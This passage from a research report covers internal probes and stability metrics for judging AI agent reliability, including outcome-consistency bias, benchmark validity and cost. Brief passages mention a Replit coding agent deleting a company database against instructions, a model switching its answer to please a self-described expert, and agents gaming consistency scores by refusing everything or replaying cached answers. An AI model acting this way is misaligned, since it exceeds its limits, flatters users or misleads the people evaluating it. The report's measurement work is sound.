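- word probabilities and agreement among six responses, plus stated confidence in the open-ended task
- the prompt

One classifier scored each block, and another combined the five scores into a baseline. The researchers then gave the combining classifier a sixth score, from a probe on a layer about 70% of the way through the model. The table gives the AUROC at each stage.

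| Model and task | Baseline | Probe alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open-ended | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, open-ended | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains were statistically significant. The probes had much higher AUROCs on the open-ended task, but they added far less there.

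The gain depends heavily on the strength of the baseline. When Li and colleagues removed the block with word probabilities and agreement, Qwen's gain on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.03 to 0.26, because the baseline fell to 0.57, a much larger drop than the combined detector's. A researcher could make almost any probe look valuable by comparing it with a weak baseline.

Strengthening the baseline reduced the gain. Llama usually explained its answers to the multiple-choice questions, and adding these explanations to the baseline cut Llama's gain from 0.060 to 0.039. Qwen's gain hardly changed because it usually replied with a single letter. For Qwen, however, the block with word probabilities and agreement scored 0.826 by itself, slightly better than the original baseline, and the gain over that block was 0.023.

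### The ceiling on the open-ended task

The open-ended gains are small partly because the baseline left little room for improvement. For Qwen, the identifier alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98. About 94% of the identifiers in the test answers also appeared in the training answers, so a classifier could learn which ones were fabricated. The baseline reached 0.9889, so even a perfect detector would have added only 0.0111.

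The gains from hidden states look much more alike across the two tasks when measured as a share of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score. They were about 14% of that distance for both models on the open-ended task, and 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama on multiple-choice questions.

Li and colleagues also tried a better probe, which read a separate statement that each identifier existed. This raised the AUROC from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain over the baseline rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

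A fairer test would use only identifiers that the classifiers had never seen, but the researchers could not run one because shared prompts and identifiers linked 99% of Qwen's answers to one another. Instead, they divided the identifiers into five groups and tested on each group in turn, with labels that covered only that group. The baseline fell to 0.81 and the gain rose to 0.029, about the same as on multiple-choice questions. The comparison is imperfect because the labels changed, but it suggests that repeated identifiers helped keep the original gain small. An operator whose model keeps inventing the same identifiers can list them, but the result is only weak evidence about errors that are new each time.

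### What a better reader of the text could find

Li and colleagues' text classifiers relied on counts of words and letter sequences. A language model can extract much more information from a text, so it might recover some of what a probe detects. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested this on a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its layers four times for each token. As the model worked through logic puzzles, a probe used its hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before it had stated an answer, to predict whether the final answer would be correct. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the words the model had chosen.

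Much of this advantage may reflect the difficulty of the puzzles. On 1,164 further puzzles, word probabilities and simple facts about the question together predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states. Adding the hidden states raised the AUROC by about 0.05, but the test was too small to rule out a gain of zero. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the probe also scored a correct answer higher than an incorrect answer to the same puzzle 74% of the time.

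However, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so much of the signal was in the visible text. Once several complete answers to a puzzle were available, combining the probe with the agreement among those answers was not measurably better than using agreement alone to decide which puzzles to leave unanswered.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also found little information about correctness in hidden states beyond what the prompt provided. A probe was at most 3 percentage points more accurate than the best predictor based only on the prompt, a difference within the noise. The paper suggests this is because correctness depends on facts about the world, which the model may have no information about. It contrasts this with refusal, which the model itself determines and its hidden states must therefore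 encode.

### Errors that a model repeats

A probe would be most useful if it could detect errors when a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence that this is possible in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They trained probes on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On mathematics problems, the probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.92, while the best predictor based on word probabilities had 0.71. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the figures were 0.95 and 0.89.

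They then sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one with the best probe score. In some categories of question, this raised Mistral's accuracy by 30 to 40 points. The categories with large gains included questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but was occasionally right. A majority vote would choose the wrong answer to all of these, so the hidden states contained information about correctness beyond how often the answers agreed.

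This method works only if the right answer appears among the samples. Recognising a repeated error from a single answer is harder. When Orgad and colleagues trained probes to identify questions with a dominant wrong answer, the probes' AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 across four models. Questions that produced many different answers were much easier to identify, at 0.84 to 0.90, but an operator can find those by sampling several answers.

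### Confidence that shifts with irrelevant details

Hidden states might also reveal a weakness that no single output can show, such as confidence that depends on irrelevant details. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) introduces the DECOY benchmark to study this. The benchmark has 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions that differ in one detail. In one family, the model must find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 metres per second, and the versions differ only in the floor area of the laboratory, which is 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres.

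A computer algebra program certifies that the detail can't affect the answer. It solves the physical law for the required quantity, here E = ½mv², and lists the variables that remain. Floor area is not among them, so the answer is 36 joules in every version. Some families instead express one quantity in different units, such as 200 watts and 0.2 kilowatts, and the program checks that these are exactly equal. Since the task has not changed, any change in the model's behaviour must come from the model.

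The measure of sensitivity is the largest fall in the log-probability of the correct answer y:

S = max over versions j of [log p(y | first version) − log p(y | version j)]

Mishra and colleagues call a family sensitive if S is at least 0.5, meaning that the probability falls by at least 39%. They fixed this threshold before training any probe. By this definition, 70 of the 140 families were sensitive for Qwen2.5-7B and 32 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 25 were sensitive for both.

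Sensitivity is a property of the model's confidence and does not mean the answer is wrong. Qwen answered the kinetic energy problem correctly in all four versions, but the probability of the correct answer fell by 64% between the first and the last. In another family, the correct torque was 6.928 newton metres, and one version mentioned a separate machine with a torque of 6.9. The log-probability of the correct answer fell by 10 in that version, but Qwen was wrong in all four. A perfect detector of sensitivity would flag both families and miss any problem that the model got wrong with steady confidence.

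### The probe and its cheapest rival

Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They averaged the state over the four versions and tested the probe only on families not used in training. Its AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.747 for a separate probe that used only one version.

The strongest output-based alternative was token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next words. The researchers trained a classifier to predict sensitivity from entropy, and also combined entropy with eight other measurements, such as prompt length. The table compares the predictors on 135 families. Its last column gives the share of sensitive families each predictor flagged when the threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of the non-sensitive families.

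| Predictor | AUROC | Sensitive families caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nine output-side measurements | 0.705 | 14% |
| Token entropy | 0.727 | 36% |
| Probe | 0.760 | 29% |
| Nine measurements and hidden states | 0.772 | 29% |

The probe's lead over entropy was 0.033, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so it is unclear which is better. At the threshold in the last column, entropy caught more of the sensitive families than the probe did. Adding hidden states to the nine measurements raised the AUROC by 0.067, but the confidence interval for that gain also just includes zero. Entropy alone did better than the nine measurements together, and the combination with hidden states improved on entropy by only 0.045.

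The probe scored much higher than other common baselines. A classifier that used the words of the prompt scored 0.651, and one that used the model's written reasoning scored 0.599. The probe would have looked far more useful if the study had compared it only with these. Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend testing probes against a trained uncertainty measure on the same problems.

### New families, other models and an intervention

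Mishra and colleagues trained a probe, froze it and tested it on 15 new families, where its AUROC was 0.820. Most of this apparent improvement came from telling two types of problem apart. Ten families restated a quantity in different units, and eight of these were sensitive. The other five contained a distracting number in the same units as the answer, and two of these were sensitive.

The 15 families form 50 pairs of one sensitive and one stable family, and the probe ordered 41 of these pairs correctly. The reported scores imply that it ordered 26 of 28 pairs correctly when the two families were of different types, but only 15 of 22 when they were of the same type. The AUROC was 0.67 within one type and 0.69 within the other, and both figures are imprecise because there were so few families. Mishra and colleagues also could not establish that the probe worked on areas of physics absent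 from its training data.

Results for other models were weaker. For Llama, the best layer was the one that represents the words before the model processes them, so Mishra and colleagues did not claim that Llama's hidden states could serve as a monitor. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek reached 0.703, but its probe used the spread of hidden states across all four versions of a problem.

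The researchers also used Qwen's internals to change its behaviour, which nobody can do from outputs alone. They switched off four attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in layer 16. On 20 highly sensitive families, this removed an average of 187% of the fall in confidence, meaning the model became more confident in the distracting version than in the first one. Almost all of the effect came from a single head. Random changes of the same size removed only 2% of the fall. Switching off the heads left accuracy on 40 other families about the same.

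This is good evidence that the head helps cause the sensitivity in Qwen. The intervention had no reliable effect in Llama or the DeepSeek model, and in Qwen it worked poorly on most of the problems with different units. It also overshot, so it is more useful for identifying a cause of the sensitivity than for correcting it.

### Do probes work on new tasks?

An operator can't train a probe on every kind of request customers will send. Orgad and colleagues therefore trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Most probes scored above chance on new datasets, but they rarely did better than a predictor based on word probabilities, which can be used on any task. The exceptions were pairs of datasets that required similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

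Other studies found the same weakness. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that linear probes generally failed on new tasks, with some exceptions. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends always testing a detector on a different dataset from the one used to train or tune it.

A probe may fail because it has learned a shortcut, such as the length of an answer, that predicts errors in only one dataset. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed such shortcuts by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to predict whether that word was appropriate. Every answer can appear with either word, so its length doesn't predict the label.

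Researchers trained probes on trivia questions for three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, then tested the probes on two other sets of questions. Probes with shortcuts removed beat ordinary ones in five of six tests. Their AUROCs were 0.68 to 0.74 on one set and 0.57 to 0.68 on the other, which is still low for a monitor.

Results on larger models are more encouraging. On Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues' linear probe beat the best output-side signal by 0.23 in AUROC on medical answers and by 0.07 on mathematics problems, though its training data included neither. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was no better than semantic entropy on mathematics, and token entropy beat it on trivia. Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with only one output-side signal at a time, so combining those signals might have narrowed the gaps.

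A large model's probes can still fail on a kind of error they weren't trained on. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of true and false statement, including logical, fictional and ethical ones. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the AUROC fell to about 0.55 when the model had changed its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. Such a probe might also miss the error when a refund agent gives in to an insistent customer. Training on all the kinds of falsehood together restored good performance, so an operator needs examples of each kind of error that matters.

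### Reading another model's text

Obeso and colleagues also had each of five models process answers that the others had generated. Their LoRA probes detected false names and dates in these answers almost as well as in the model's own, with AUROCs typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The probes therefore seem to depend mostly on information about the subject stored in the model processing the answer, and only slightly on internal signs of uncertainty found only in the model that generated it.

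This weakens the claim that hidden states reveal something unique about the model under test, but it makes probes more widely usable. An airline that rents a closed model could run that model's answers through an open-weight model and apply a probe to the open-weight model's hidden states. The open-weight model must encode enough knowledge for the probe to detect the errors, and the probes did worse on text from larger models.

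A probe has to be used on the model it was trained on. *CHORD* (2026) reports a pilot study in which detectors trained on one model's hidden states were applied directly to another's. Three well-known methods fell to near chance, even though all three models were of similar size and had hidden states of the same length. This is consistent with the results of Obeso and colleagues, who moved text between models but kept each probe on its original model.

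### The case for probes on cost and timing

Defenders of internal monitoring can accept that outputs contain much of the same information and still argue that hidden states provide it sooner and with less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) argues this for the probes described earlier, which need a single run instead of repeated sampling. The signal they read is present before the model writes its first word, and they worked better on new tasks than probes trained directly on correctness.

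Suppose an airline's AI agent handles 10,000 requests a day, and each answer costs one cent to generate. Sampling ten answers per request instead of one would add $900 a day, not including the cost of comparing the answers' meanings. A linear probe on an 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 8,000 operations per token, two for each number in the hidden state. The model itself needs about 16 billion operations per token, so the probe would add almost nothing to the cost of generating an answer.

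A probe's main expense is its training data. If the airline needed 10,000 labelled answers at 50 cents each, it would spend $5,000 and recover the money in about six days. A company with 100 requests a day would save $9 a day and need about 18 months to recover the same amount. By then it would probably have changed models and had to retest the probe or train a new one, so sampling may suit it better.

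Sampling is not always more accurate than a probe. In Li and colleagues' multiple-choice test, the probe alone scored slightly higher than the full baseline for Qwen and clearly higher for Llama, although the baseline used six responses per question. The baseline scored higher on the open-ended task.

Probes are also faster. Measuring sensitivity directly on DECOY requires running all four versions of a problem. One pass through Qwen took 0.34 seconds, so four in a row would take about 1.4 seconds, while the probe needs only one pass on one version. A real customer's request also comes in only one version, so someone would have to write the others. Sampled answers can be generated in parallel, but the operator still has to wait for them to finish before comparing them.

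Probes have no cost advantage over word probabilities, because the model produces these probabilities in the same pass as the hidden states. An operator who can see the probabilities should try them first and add a probe only if it catches more errors on the operator's own requests. The operator can also use either method to choose which requests to sample again. If the airline sampled extra answers only for the tenth of requests that looked most doubtful, it would spend $90 a day instead of $900, but it would still miss any errors in the requests that had not looked doubtful.

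## Can stability be defined and validly measured?

Some researchers test whether a model's hidden states can predict how stable its behaviour is. These tests need a valid measure of stability, but the several measures in use can give the same system very different scores, and few researchers have checked that the scores measure what their names suggest.

### What counts as the same output

Suppose an airline's agent handles the same valid claim for $200 four times.

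| Run | Message to the customer | Actions, in order | Final record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I've refunded your $200." | Look up booking, check policy, pay | $200 paid |
| 2 | "Your $200 refund has gone through." | Look up booking, check policy, pay | $200 paid |
| 3 | "We have paid back your $200." | Check policy, look up booking, pay | $200 paid |
| 4 | "Your refund of $200 is complete." | Look up booking, check policy | Nothing paid |

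A simple stability score is the share of pairs of runs that match, and four runs form six pairs. No two messages have identical wording, so the score for wording is 0. Only runs 1 and 2 took the same actions in the same order, so the score for actions is 1/6, or 0.17. Runs 1, 2 and 3 left the same final record, so three pairs match and the score for the final record is 0.5. All four messages mean the same thing, so the score for meaning is 1.

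The best choice depends on what people need from the system. An auditor may care about the order of the actions, and a program that reads the agent's messages may fail if the wording changes. The customer cares about the money. The agent never paid it in run 4, yet a company that compared only the meaning of the messages would call this agent perfectly stable.

Formatting can also affect the score, since a fixed template could make texts look alike even if their meaning varied. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's outputs become more alike when it has to keep facts, heuristics and emotions apart, and separates the effect on format from the effect on meaning.

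A comparison of final results can cover the results themselves or only whether each run succeeded. Outcome consistency, the measure used by Rabanser and colleagues, is based only on success, so it treats any two failures as the same. An agent that denies a valid $200 claim on one run and pays $2,000 on the next fails both times and therefore counts as consistent.

*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) uses a similar score. A model answers each yes-or-no question three times and gets a stability of 1 if all three answers are right or all three are wrong. Because "maybe" and "unclear" count as wrong, a model that answers "no", "maybe" and "unclear" when the correct answer is "yes" would also get a 1. Mehta avoids this problem by comparing the answers themselves and also records the earliest step at which an agent's runs take different actions.

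### The bias in outcome consistency

The outcome consistency formula, (2p − 1)², gives a perfect score of 1 to an agent whose success rate p is zero. This is intended, but it can make an agent look most dependable on hard tasks. Some models that Rabanser and colleagues tested were more consistent on harder GAIA questions, probably because they failed those questions every time.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a mathematical study of what can be learned from repeated runs, states that dropping tasks because all or none of the other models solve them generally biases its estimates. It is safer to keep every task and report accuracy beside consistency.

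Outcome consistency has another problem, which is that a small number of runs makes the score too high on average. The tester doesn't know p and has to use p̂, the success rate observed in K runs. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. The average of 2p̂ − 1 is 2p − 1. If the runs are independent, the variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/K, and doubling p̂ multiplies its variance by four. Therefore

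average of (2p̂ − 1)² = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

The refund agent with p = 0.6 has a true score of 0.04. With five runs, the extra term is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 5 = 0.192, so the agent's measured score averages about 0.23. The table shows the effect for other agents and numbers of runs.

| True success rate | True score | Average with 3 runs | Average with 5 runs | Average with 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
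| 50% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bias matters most when comparing studies that used different numbers of runs. If every agent in a study has the same number of runs, the bias doesn't change their expected order, but it shrinks the gaps between them. With five runs, the gaps are 80% of their true size on average.

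To correct the bias, the tester can use

corrected score = 1 − 4 × K/(K − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂)

The factor K/(K − 1) is necessary because p̂(1 − p̂) underestimates p(1 − p) on average. With five runs, the corrected score is 1 for five successes, 0.2 for four and −0.2 for three. The tester should keep negative scores, because the scores average to the true value only if they are included. For the refund agent, the scores average 0.04.

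With five runs per task, the correction changes a measured score S to (5S − 1)/4, and it also works on benchmark averages. On GAIA, it lowers GPT-5.5's outcome consistency from 0.60 to 0.50 and GPT-5.2's from 0.58 to about 0.48. On τ-bench, it lowers GPT-5.5's from 0.83 to 0.79. The gap between the two models on GAIA stays small, which supports the conclusion that consistency has barely improved, but both models are less consistent than the published scores suggest.

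An earlier preprint by Rabanser and colleagues had a more serious fault. Its formula was 1 minus the ratio of the sample variance of the results to p̂(1 − p̂). With five runs, this ratio is 1.25 for any mixture of successes and failures, so an agent with four successes would get the same score, −0.25, as one with three. In the later version, Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for spotting a mistake in the calculation.

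Even the corrected score assumes that runs are independent. If a tester does all five runs while a website is down, the runs may all fail and make the agent look consistent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that such correlation biases estimates from repeated runs. Comparing only runs from different batches avoids the bias if the batches are independent and have the same expected success rate.

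Measures of robustness can have a similar bias, because a tester who tries each wording only once may blame the wording for ordinary variation between runs. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) separates variation between versions of a task from variation between runs of the same version. It proves that, for a fixed budget, running each version once gives the most precise estimate of the average loss of accuracy. But separating the two kinds of variation requires at least two runs of each version.

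### Four tests from psychometrics

An unbiased score can still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists face the same difficulty because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) traces their standards to Cronbach and Meehl (1955), Loevinger (1957) and Messick (1989). Four common tests are:

- **Repeat measurement:** a second round of testing should give similar scores.
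- **Agreement:** the score should correlate with other measures of the same property.
- **Separation:** the score should not correlate with measures of a different property.
- **Prediction:** the score should predict something outside the test.

*Designing Psychometric Bias Measures for ChatBots* (2025) describes the first three for measures of racial bias. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) shows how to apply such tests to questionnaires on racism, sexism and morality. Based on studies of people, the researchers expected racism and sexism scores to correlate positively and moderately. As a test of prediction, they also expected models with high sexism scores to use sexist language in reference letters. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) argues that a measure without evidence of validity is only a "decorative score".

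Repeat measurement comes first because noise limits what the other tests can show. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) states that a score's correlation with any outcome can't exceed the square root of the correlation between two rounds of measuring it. If the two rounds correlate at 0.40, the limit is √0.40, or about 0.63, even if the outcome is measured without error. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) reports that the correlation between rounds is typically 0.65 to 0.85 for short personality questionnaires given to people.

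### Testing the output-stability scores

An unstable agent can have a repeatable stability score. If an agent succeeds half the time on every task, a good measure should give it a low score every time the test is run. Checking whether the score is repeatable therefore requires repeating the whole test. Rabanser and colleagues report standard errors, but they don't report a second run of the test with the same agents.

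Chance could change their scores noticeably. For an agent with a 60% chance of success on each of the 26 airline tasks, average outcome consistency would vary from round to round with a standard deviation of about 0.055, larger than the 0.03 gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The score would vary less for an agent that always gets the same result on most tasks.

*PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark for engineering design, repeated all 26 of its tasks three times with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It measured how well the tasks' scores matched from round to round with an intraclass correlation, which for three rounds is

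(T − E) / (T + 2E)

where T measures how much the tasks' average scores differ and E measures the variation left after removing differences between tasks and between rounds. If T is 0.10 and E is 0.01, the correlation is 0.75. Adding very easy and very hard tasks might double T and raise the correlation to 0.86, although the agent would be just as erratic as before. The study also covered only one combination of model and agent software, so it can't show whether the measure ranks different agents the same way each time.

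Researchers who have already run each task ten times could check this without new runs. They could compute each agent's stability from five of the runs and again from the other five, then compare the results.

Evidence on agreement between measures is mixed. Gemini 3.5 Flash had higher outcome consistency than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the order reversed when Rabanser and colleagues included actions and resources. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, suggested testing how strongly Rabanser and colleagues' twelve measures correlate, because an overall score could count the same property twice. However, when the four models Mehta tested were ranked by variation in their number of steps, the order was the same on research questions and programming tasks. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so the two rankings would match by chance about 4% of the time.

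Outcome consistency partly depends on accuracy, because an agent that almost always succeeds or almost always fails must score highly on it. Consistency scores can also reflect test conditions, such as the temperature settings that Rabanser and colleagues could not control in reasoning models.

Separation is a bigger problem for a signal proposed by Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*. They wanted to detect when a model "loses the thread" during its reasoning, using only its word probabilities. At each token t they calculate

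I = D + λH

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the current probabilities and those at the previous token, H is the entropy of the current probabilities, and λ is a weight set to 1. The highest value of I in a run is its instability.

On 300 school mathematics problems, this "instability" score predicted Llama-3.2-1B's errors with an AUROC of 0.657. Entropy alone reached 0.650, while divergence, the part of the score that measures change, reached only 0.511. Almost all of the score's predictive power therefore came from entropy, which measures ordinary uncertainty.

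The signal failed on ReClor, a set of logic questions, where the model got only 8 of 300 answers right under the study's strict grading. The AUROC was 0.05, meaning that correct answers almost always looked less stable than wrong ones. Chen, Cheng and colleagues attribute this to errors the model made without any sign of instability, which their signal is not designed to catch.

The strongest evidence that output-stability scores are valid comes from prediction. Mehta and others showed that agreement between runs predicts correct answers, although the strength of the relationship varies by model and task. Evidence from outside benchmarks is much weaker. Rabanser and colleagues concluded that testing could have revealed the weaknesses behind three well-known failures before release, including one in which a Replit coding agent deleted a company's database despite instructions not to make such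 changes. But they matched their measures to the failures afterwards and did not run the measures on the systems involved.

One of the matches is also mistaken. Rabanser and colleagues write that New York City's chatbot for businesses gave different wrong answers to ten journalists who asked the same question. They expect that low outcome consistency would have revealed this. But ten wrong answers give a success rate of zero, and so an outcome consistency of 1. A measure that compared the answers would have detected the variation.

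### Testing the internal indices

Ugail and Howard checked whether their composite index, adapted from measures of brain activity, depends on which parts of the model they record. They recomputed it using only early or late layers, and using a quarter or half of the recorded numbers. They report that reasoning prompts scored highest in both sets of layers. However, in their figures for the early layers, the intact model scored 0.20 on these prompts, lower than the 0.44 for the model with some attention heads removed.

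These checks reused the same 75 runs, so they do not show whether new runs would give similar scores. Ugail and Howard leave it to future work to test whether the index agrees with other dynamical measures and predicts task performance.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, did more to validate their indices. They tested 16 open-weight models on 4,411 facts and mathematics problems, asking about each one in its original form and with changes of phrasing, format, context or language. Their main index, latent state stability (LSS), shows how far the hidden state for an item moves when the question changes. They calculate it as follows:

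1. For each kind of change, average the hidden states just before the model starts its answer.
2. Remove any shift that affects all items alike, such as the effect of switching to another language.
3. Measure the remaining distance from the hidden state for the original question, and divide it by the typical distance between two different items of the same type.
4. Take the median of these ratios over the kinds of change, and average it over the last quarter of the model's layers. If the result is d, LSS is 1/(1 + d).

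LSS is 1 if the hidden state does not move and 0.5 if it moves as far as the typical distance to another item. A companion index, knowledge topology stability (KTS), is 1 if the ranking of item pairs by distance stays the same when the questions change.

The published averages for the 16 models give a correlation of 0.87 between LSS and KTS. Both indices come from the same hidden states, so their agreement is weaker evidence of validity than it seems. The correlation between LSS and accuracy across models is only about 0.05. LSS therefore passes the test of being separate from accuracy, but it can't help a buyer choose the more accurate model. For example, Gemma-3-1B had a higher LSS than Qwen2.5-32B on the mathematics problems (0.68 compared with 0.57), although it solved only 2% of them and Qwen2.5-32B solved 76%.

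It is also unclear how much of the movement matters. Qwen2.5-7B had an average LSS of 0.41 on factual questions, a movement of about 1.5 times the typical distance between two different facts, yet it answered 81% of the questions correctly.

To test whether the indices predict accuracy, Shi and colleagues calculated them from some kinds of change and measured accuracy under another kind, using only questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 83.8% on questions with high LSS and 66.3% on those with low LSS. It was 90.1% on questions with high KTS and 65.8% on those with low KTS.

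### The problem of circular validation

An internal index that is high whenever a model's answers stay the same does not necessarily measure reliability, because the answers can be consistently wrong. For example, a refund agent that denies every valid claim could have stable hidden states and stable answers, and would then score high on the index.

Some correlation between an internal stability index and output stability is expected, because the model computes its outputs from its hidden states. When the two disagree, comparing them can't show which is right. If the hidden states vary but the answers stay the same, the index may have detected a weakness that isn't visible in the outputs, or it may be measuring variation that has no effect. Detecting such weaknesses is the main reason to have an internal index, so researchers have to validate it against something other than output stability,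 such as correct answers or later failures.

This problem also affects Shi and colleagues' test, although it compares their indices with correctness. They included only questions that the model had first answered correctly, and each question has one correct answer. A model that answers correctly again has therefore given the same answer again, so the test measures output stability. Their finding that hidden states under one kind of change can predict answers under another is still useful.

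A less circular test would include questions that the model initially got wrong. If answers with high LSS were more likely to be right initially, LSS would carry information about correctness. If high LSS meant only that right answers stayed right and wrong answers stayed wrong, it would measure stability alone. Liang and colleagues avoided this circularity in their study of conversations by comparing hidden states with whether agents completed their tasks.

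### Weights, graders and thresholds

Composite scores require weights, and there is rarely a clear reason to prefer one set over another. Outcome consistency has a weight of one ninth (a third of a third) in Rabanser and colleagues' overall score, so if it fell from 1 to 0, the overall score would fall by just 0.11.

The choice of weights can change which agent ranks first. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 for consistency, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for predictability, while agent B scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85. With equal weights, B leads by 0.78 to 0.77. If consistency counts double, A leads by 0.80 to 0.76. The PREreview reviewer criticises the lack of guidance on setting weights for particular uses. At a minimum, a tester should publish the separate scores and check whether the ranking stays the same under other reasonable weights.

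Equal weights can also exaggerate tiny differences. In Ugail and Howard's index, metastability averaged between 0.039 and 0.041 in all five conditions, but standardising gives it as much influence as the other part of the index.

Graders add their own errors. If a grader gives the wrong verdict on a random 5% of runs, an agent that always succeeds will appear to succeed 95% of the time, and its measured outcome consistency will fall from 1 to 0.9², or 0.81, even with unlimited runs. Rabanser and colleagues avoided this for outcomes by checking database records and exact answers, but they used a language model to grade safety.

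How often such graders change their verdicts depends on the model, the instructions and the task. *L2-Bench* (2026), a language-teaching benchmark, had several models mark the same 76 criteria three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict on 3.9% of criteria without reference guidance in its prompt, and on none with it. DeepSeek V3.2 changed its verdict on 5.3% with the guidance. Judging whole agents seems harder. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 compared agents three times and reached the same verdict every time in only 76.3% of cases.

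A grader that gives consistent ratings may still be wrong. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) used a model to predict people's ratings of an experience from what they had written. The model gave the same rating all three times in 80.9% of 11,020 cases, but its ratings agreed with the ground truth only 67% of the time.

Researchers can also make a measure look better than it is by choosing its settings after seeing the results. If they try 20 useless thresholds, each with an independent 5% chance of appearing significant, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Chen, Cheng and colleagues guarded against this by fixing λ in advance. They also reported that 46% of runs whose instability peaked early were right, compared with 14% of those that peaked late. The early group did better under all nine pairs of cut-offs they tried, but the late group never had more than 19 runs.

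A setting can be wrong even if it is fixed in advance. Ugail and Howard chose 0.7 as the best value for the Hurst exponent, which averaged 0.72 for reasoning and 0.67 for repetition. If they had chosen 0.65, which is also within the range for waking brains, repetition would have scored higher than reasoning on this part of the index.

### Gaming the score

Once a score affects which systems people buy, developers have a reason to raise it by any means. Rabanser and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of security. The easiest way to raise outcome consistency is to fail every time. An agent that refused every request in the same way and reported zero confidence would score 1 on outcome consistency, both measures of action consistency, and predictability. Reporting accuracy beside these scores would show that the agent never completes a task.

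A subtler method is to store the first answer to each request and return it whenever the same text arrives. This would give perfect consistency in a test that repeats identical prompts, but it would not help a customer who worded the request differently. Testers can detect it by mixing rewordings with exact repeats and by keeping some tasks private.

### When variety is desirable

Some users do not want the same output every time. Rabanser and colleagues discuss this objection, using the example of a brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas in every session, which would score highly for consistency but be poor for brainstorming. Training a model for consistency may also discourage the exploration that helps it learn new strategies.

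They reply that their scores describe behaviour, and that users can reweight or leave out any that conflict with their purpose. This answers the objection to the individual measures but weakens the case for an overall score. If two companies leave out different measures, their overall scores cannot be compared.

It is better to define stability by what the user needs to stay the same. Someone who asks for an advertising slogan may want different words each time, but every slogan should be short, accurate and legal to use. A tester can ignore the wording and measure how consistently the tool meets those requirements. If variety is also a requirement, the tester can treat a session that produces ten ideas as one run and check whether every session contains enough different ideas.

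## Do measurements made before release hold in use?

An airline that tests its AI refund agent in March wants to know how the agent will treat customers in July. Engineers define reliability for a given set of conditions, so the March result applies in July only if the conditions are much the same. It is disputed whether conditions usually stay that similar between testing and use.

### When test results carry over

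The argument for relying on pre-release tests is that a model, unlike a pump, does not wear out. If the airline keeps the same model, instructions and tools, and customers keep asking for the same things, an agent that succeeded on 95% of requests in March should succeed on about 95% in July.

An operator can do a lot to keep these conditions steady. Many providers let customers request a dated version of a model, so the airline can stay on the version it tested until it has tested the next one. To get representative tasks, it can take a random sample of last month's requests. It can then have the agent decide each one without paying anyone, and compare the decisions with those of experienced staff. It should also run each request several times to catch occasional failures.

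*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now partly automates that step in its own daily work.

### What can change

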